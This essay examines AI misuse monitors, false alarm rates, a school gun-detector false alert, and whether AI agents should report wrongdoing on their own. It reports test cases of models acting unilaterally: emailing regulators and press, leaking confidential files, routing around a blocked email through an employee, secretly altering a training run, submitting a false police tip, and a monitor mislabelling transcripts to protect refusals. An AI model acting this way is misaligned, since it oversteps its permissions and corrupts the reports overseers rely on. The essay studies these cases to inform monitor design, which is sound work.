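In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers meant to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. They also made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In January 2026, Anthropic described a version that refused about 0.05%.

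On a service with a billion conversations a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% would still mean 500,000 refusals a day. Suppose one conversation in a million is a real attempt to make a weapon and the classifier catches 95% of these. Its likelihood ratio would be 1,900, higher than that of the monitor in the billion-account example, yet only about one refusal in 500 would be correct. That is probably accurate enough for declining to answer a question, but far too inaccurate to justify calling the police.

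Other published figures are harder to interpret. When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, it reported that a monitor for biological threats had caught 98.7% of the dangerous conversations that testers produced. A monitor that blocked every conversation would have caught 100%, so a catch rate means little without the false positive rate.

An average over all users also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. If one conversation in 100 concerns biology, and all the wrongful refusals occur in those conversations, an overall rate of 0.05% means a rate of 5% for biology. A virologist who asks 20 questions a day would then be wrongly refused about once a day, while most people would never be. The same applies to security engineers, whose job involves asking how attacks work so they can stop them.

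Companies have responded by making exceptions for people they have vetted. OpenAI has offered special access to life science researchers. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it sent requests that looked like risky hacking to a less capable model, and let security professionals regain full access by proving their identity. This gives wrongly flagged users unusually quick redress. It also makes restored access less likely to go to an attacker, because a vetted researcher is less likely than a stranger to be planning an attack.

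Vetting can't rule out every threat, though. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and he would almost certainly have passed. Vetting also favours people at large institutions over students and independent researchers, who find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate.

### A budget for false alarms

Researchers often compare monitors by first setting a limit on false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* lets each monitor flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts and then measures how many attacks it catches. Its roughly 6,200 transcripts show AI agents at work, and some of the transcripts contain attacks. In one kind of attack, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. In another, hidden instructions hijack the agent.

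Within that budget, most of the monitors built on one model caught between 78% and 96% of the split-up tasks, which gives them likelihood ratios of roughly 8 to 10. Hidden instructions were much harder for monitors that judged what the user and the tools had written instead of what the agent did. One of these flagged 63% of harmless transcripts even at its strictest useful cutoff, so it could not meet the budget.

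Allowing a false positive rate of 10% makes it easy to compare monitors, but no large service could operate with that many false alarms. A service with a billion conversations a day could have up to 100 million of them. A fixed limit also doesn't suit every intervention. A rate of 10% might be reasonable for pausing an agent while a second program checks its work, but absurd for suspending the user.

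The benchmark also tests timing, counting a flag only if it falls between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. By this measure, the same monitors succeeded on only 14% to 50% of the split-up tasks, mostly because they flagged too early. The researchers examined 21 of the early flags, and many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, the transcript contained nothing harmful yet.

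A monitor meant to prevent catastrophe is supposed to flag early, so some of these "errors" would be welcome in practice. But at an early step there is less evidence that the user means harm, and an agent that stops whenever a task begins to look odd will abandon a lot of legitimate work.

Whether a flag is a false alarm depends on what the monitor is for. When the agent immediately refused a harmful request, monitors that focused on its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts on most models. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. But for a company watching for dangerous users, a refused request for help with an attack might be the most important part of the conversation. A company that uses one score both to control its model and to decide which users to report will therefore get at least one of those decisions wrong quite often.

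### How a bag of crisps became a gun

On 20 October 2025, software that watches school cameras for guns flagged a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was waiting with friends after football practice, and the software had mistaken his crumpled crisp bag for a gun.

Human review caught the error when the school system's security staff looked at the image, saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal, who had also received the alert, did not realise that the staff had cancelled it and reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who asked the local station for help.

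The student told reporters that about eight police cars arrived and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel, and handcuffed him. They searched him, found nothing, and showed him the picture they had responded to.

The alert had gone to both the security staff and the principal, but the cancellation did not reach the principal in a form that anyone would notice. After that, each person had less information than the one before. The security staff had studied an image, while the officers arrived expecting an armed person and had no reason to ask whether someone had already ruled that out.

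Omnilert, which supplies the software, said the process had worked as intended, and the school superintendent said the software had done its job by raising an alert for people to check. Both statements are defensible if the process ends with the security staff's decision, but for the student it continued after that. A better detector would make false alerts rarer but would not eliminate them, and a simple rule would have kept this one from leading to a police call. Whoever cancels an alert should have to notify everyone who received it, and anyone about to call the police should first have to check that the alert is still active.

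That check would take seconds, which matters because a real gunman could start shooting at any moment. Meanwhile, the school could lock its doors, which would protect the people inside and do little harm if the suspected gun is only a snack. The student said he now waits indoors after practice.

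## Should an AI intervene by itself or leave the decision to people?

The gun detector in Baltimore County could only raise an alert, so people made the decisions that sent armed officers to the school. An AI agent with an email account can contact the police without anyone's approval. Some agents have done this in tests, and the results suggest how well they judge when to do it.

### What models have done when they could act

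In May 2025 Anthropic described one such test in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour in safety tests. The model was working as an assistant in a simulated drug company, where a simulated user asked it a simple question. It found evidence in the company's files that executives planned to hide 55 serious side effects from the regulator. Before the user could step in, the model emailed two government agencies, copying a third and a news organisation. It signed the email as a clinical data analyst and offered to testify.

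The instructions had encouraged this behaviour by telling the model to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. Anthropic saw similar but milder actions under subtler instructions. In 414 simulated conversations, many of them designed to provoke bad behaviour, a classifier found 58 cases (14%) in which Opus 4 took surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested, though not all were reports to outsiders. BGR quotes an Anthropic researcher as clarifying that reporting required unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

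Other companies' models did the same. Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* describes SnitchBench, a test by the developer Theo Browne in which models find evidence of wrongdoing. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 contacted the government in every run and the media in 80%, while OpenAI's o4-mini was among the least likely to report anyone.

These tests measure how readily a model reports apparent wrongdoing, but not how often its reports are right. In October 2025, Anthropic came closer to measuring false alarms. Its researchers hid evidence of misconduct in the files of fictional organisations and changed one feature at a time. Models reported less when they had less autonomy, when leaders were not involved, and when the misconduct was milder. But some models tried to report organisations for acts that the files described as harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or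 dumping clean water in the ocean. Anthropic suggested that the models were responding more to familiar story patterns than to harm.

*Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a false alarm in a test where a model runs a simulated vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to restock the machine and misread the rule for when a business has failed. It decided to close the business and, when its account kept paying the usual $2 daily fee, tried to report the "unauthorized" charges to the FBI. The business was still open, so the fee was still due.

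Later models seldom contact outsiders, even when they have good reason to be worried. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed 13 models in a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety claim. Managers told the model to drop its objections, and a folder of evidence later disappeared. Claude Opus 4.7 sent or tried to send confidential information outside the company in 3 of 20 runs, six models did so in 1 of 20, and the other six never did. That makes 9 runs out of 260, or about 3%. By the rule of three, a model that never did so in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 15%. The researchers built the scenario by searching for failures in particular models, so these rates can't be used to rank the models or predict how they would behave in ordinary work.

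A model can also act through a person. In one run, the company's systems blocked Claude Opus 4.5 from emailing outside auditors. The model then showed the evidence to a frightened junior employee, offered her every document it had, and helped her word an innocent-looking question for researchers at other companies. She posted the question. The employee made the final decision, but she based it mostly on what the model had told her.

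Behaviour also varied between runs of the same scenario. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 work on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment from investors. In one run it helped conceal the payment, in another it refused to send a misleading notice, and in a third it told a lawyer and warned investors after the founder ordered it to stop.

At least one false report from an AI has reached a police force. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented an eyewitness account of an unsolved murder and submitted it through the Philadelphia police's tip form. Anthropic had told the model to complete tasks on randomly chosen websites. According to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), a spam filter stopped the message before detectives saw it.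 Anthropic found it in its logs more than ten weeks later. The model was filling in a form rather than trying to prevent a crime, but the case shows that a false report can go unnoticed for weeks.

### The case for restraint

Anthropic trains Claude with a document it calls a constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It published a new version in January 2026 and acknowledged in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the model might not always follow it. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out unauthorised reports to outsiders, at least for now. If Claude objects to a task, Anthropic wants it to raise its concerns or decline to continue.

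Anthropic gives several reasons for Claude not to intervene by itself. Claude often sees only part of a situation and may not know what innocent explanation exists or whether someone is already investigating. It usually cannot verify what it reads, take a day to think, or ask a trusted colleague. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. Many copies of the model run at once, so they can repeat one mistake in many conversations. A chain of reasonable-looking steps can also lead to a harmful conclusion, as it did with the vending machine.

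Deception is a serious risk because hoaxers already use false reports to send police after people. In December 2017 a man falsely reported a shooting and hostages at a house in Wichita, Kansas, and an officer shot and killed an unarmed resident, Andrew Finch. If AI agents reported whatever crimes they found, a hoaxer could trigger a false report just by putting a forged memo in a folder that an agent was going to read.

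Researchers also often stage misconduct for models. The drug company, the founder and the AI company in these tests were all fictional. So a model that finds a memo in which executives plan to hide patients' deaths is probably more likely to be in a test than in a criminal company. The memo is weaker evidence of wrongdoing for the model than for a human employee, who has seen the office and met the executives.

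The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, for example against helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. These restrict what Claude does, but don't require it to stop others from making such weapons. Claude can therefore obey all the prohibitions at once by refusing to act. A duty to prevent every attack with such weapons would have no obvious limit, and a hoaxer could exploit it as Pascal's mugger would. The drawback is that Claude could refuse to help a plotter and then do nothing while the plotter found help elsewhere.

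OpenAI reaches almost the same rule by a different argument. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". Lynch and colleagues quote a rule in the Spec against acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality", for example by whistleblowing. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, which it does not want its models to pursue autonomously.

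Anthropic's rule rests largely on the limits of Claude's present judgement, so the company could relax it as models improve. OpenAI's rests more on who has the authority to choose a model's goals, and better judgement would not change who has that authority. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgement while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the new version as similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Neither company's rule for its models prevents its staff from making referrals.

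### When many monitors can act

Restraint matters more when several monitors watch for the same threat. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of well-meaning agents, any one of which can take an action that affects everyone. If each relies on its own judgement, the group will act too often, because the agent that most overestimates the benefit decides for all of them.

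Suppose an action would do one unit of net harm, and each agent's estimate of its value is typically off by about one unit in either direction. With normally distributed errors, a single agent would wrongly expect a benefit 16% of the time. In a group of five independent agents, at least one would make this mistake 58% of the time.

The same calculation applies to monitors. If each of n independent monitors has a probability q of wrongly acting, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The table uses a q of 1%. Its middle column uses the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of correlated errors, with the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found between the errors of three leading models.

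| Number of monitors | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 6% | 1% |

The average number of wrongful actions is the same in every column (ten with 1,000 monitors), even though identical monitors may look safest. Independent monitors would take about ten wrongful actions on nearly every occasion, while identical ones would take none on 99 occasions out of 100 and 1,000 on the other. Independent errors are worse if a single action does all the damage, such as publishing the recipe for a pathogen. When the damage grows with the number of actions, identical errors can be worse. For example, a police force that could handle ten false reports could not handle 1,000 in the same minute.

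Copies of a model can behave differently in the same situation because their outputs are partly random. Claude Opus 4.7 disclosed information in 3 of 20 runs of the same scenario. At that rate, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one of ten copies in that situation would disclose something. Misleading evidence could therefore make every copy more likely to act, though chance would determine which ones did.

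Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an agent avoids acting alone on a question that the group should settle. It could discuss the question with the others, defer to a collective decision, or take into account that nobody else has acted. Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 90. If two equally good, independent monitors examine the same case and do not flag it, the combined likelihood ratio falls to about 0.9. This combination of results is slightly more likely in a harmless case than in a real threat.

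Critics think the principle would suppress too much useful dissent. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support conformity. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every group, because agents who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. That argument applies only to models that allow for their own mistakes, unlike the model that tried to report a $2 fee to the FBI.

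### Threats that people miss or ignore

Some events happen too fast for people to review. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. A program with permission to stop the firm's own orders could have prevented most of the loss, and a false alarm would only have delayed some trades.

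People can also suppress a warning. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Prosenjit Poddar, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

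Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents* that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, the therapist might warn the victim, tell the police or take some other step. Psychiatrists had objected that they could not predict violence reliably. The court answered that the lives that might be saved justified the risk of some unnecessary warnings.

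Later evidence gives some support to the psychiatrists. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states that adopted different versions of the rule and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is far from conclusive because states differ in many other ways, but it fits the concern that people will stop confiding in chatbots.

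Tarasoff's death is a good argument for giving warnings a second route when the first one fails, but a weaker one for letting a model contact the police, because the psychologist had met Poddar several times, could ask him questions and had professional training. A legal duty like his would also fit an AI company better than its model, because the company can employ investigators and a court can hold it responsible for ignoring a flag.

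### How well people review flags

Experiments show that people often go along with a computer's mistakes, whereas the case for leaving decisions to people assumes that they will correct the monitor's. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked students to watch gauges in a simple flight simulator, some of them with help from a computer. When the computer failed to mention an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When it recommended a wrong action, students using it followed the advice about 65% of the time, even though their gauges contradicted it.

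Experienced reviewers are better at rejecting an AI's mistakes, but they still accept too many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. If reviewers rejected 46% of the million false flags in the billion-account example, they would approve about 540,000 of them.

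Classifying a mammogram is different from investigating a threat, and reviewers who rarely see a real threat may make the opposite mistake of dismissing real ones, because of the prevalence effect described earlier. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, as if screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If reviewers in the billion-account example also missed 30% of real threats, they would dismiss about 30 of the 99 correctly flagged plotters. They might well miss more, because only one flag in 10,000 is correct in that example.

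Whether reviewers trust a monitor too much or too little therefore probably depends on how often it has been right. People can still contribute despite either problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. But adding the AI tended to help when people were better than it at the task. This fits the benefits cases, where reviewers helped most when they had evidence the software lacked.

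Companies can also design the review to reduce both kinds of error. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. A company could put invented plots into its reviewers' queue in the same way, as long as nobody could report one to the police.

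Human review also can't help if the monitor withholds its flags. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied, to which the correct answer was "no". When told that a "no" would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 85.6% of the time. When told that training would instead penalise responses labelled "yes", it answered wrongly 16.7% of the time. The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the effect might be smaller with other material.

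An AI monitor could do the same with a threat. If it predicts that a flag would send armed officers to a teenager's home, it might label the conversation harmless, and no reviewer would see it. The monitor would in effect have made the decision while appearing to leave it to people. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, mostly because the model then abstained. A company should therefore define its labels precisely, allow the monitor to abstain, and send every abstention to a person.

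### Between acting alone and only raising a flag

An AI that cannot contact the police can still report a problem to its user or to someone else in the organisation, and clear instructions make this much more likely. Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, gave four models simple research tasks on a simulated message board, where some pages contained notes to another AI. One kind of note asked the other AI to cancel a reservation and hide the change. When a harmful note was in plain text, the models told their user about a message for another AI in 16 of 128 sessions, compared with 127 of 128 when the user had asked to hear about such messages.

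The instruction to mention anything odd was less effective when a simple cipher disguised the notes. The models then reported only 70 of 128 harmful notes, partly because a provider's filter cut off many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's sessions. As instructed, they also reported most of the harmless notes, including 116 of the 128 in plain text. A company that gives its agents this instruction should therefore expect many flags about harmless things.

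An agent can also pause its own task, which requires no power over anyone else. This is fast, and people can usually reverse it by telling the agent to continue. But if an agent that runs a town's pumps stops, it could cause the shortage it is trying to prevent. Models also sometimes interfere with work that isn't their own. In 11 of 20 runs of another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly blocked or altered a research team's training run without permission. The team knew what had happened and could reverse it, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro made secret changes in 11 of its 20 runs.

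People can grant the AI narrow authority in advance to act on threats that leave no time for review. At the water works, for example, the company might let its monitor suspend an account for one hour if a user asks for both staff schedules and a way to disable the pumps. The monitor would have to alert a reviewer at once. This is the temporary hold described earlier, but the company decides beforehand what may trigger it, how long it lasts and who must check it.

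A daily limit would reduce the harm when many copies of the model make the same error at once. Suppose the monitor normally places 40 such holds a day and the limit is 100. If a faulty update made it flag a million users, they would lose 100 hours of access in total instead of a million. An attacker could use up the limit with fake threats, though, so reaching it should bring in more reviewers and not just stop the holds.

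| What the AI may do | In the water works case | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report internally | Alert the reviewer on duty | A person can check the context | The reviewer may be slow or ignore it |
| Pause its own task | Stop answering the user | It is immediate and easy to reverse | The user can look for help elsewhere |
| Use narrow authority | Suspend the account for an hour | It buys time for a check | The rule may be wrong, and attackers can learn it |
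| Contact anyone it chooses | Email the police | Nobody can suppress the warning | Hoaxes and mistakes reach the police directly |

Internal reports fail when the managers who receive them are part of the problem, as in the fictional AI company. Human employees face the same difficulty, and American law requires listed companies to give staff a way to send accounting complaints to the board's audit committee. A company could give its AI agents a similar channel to an independent body with the power to investigate. The agents would not have to decide whether to trust a journalist or a regulator, and managers could not suppress their warnings. Anthropic's constitution already allows Claude to report concerns through a channel that someone with the proper authority has approved.
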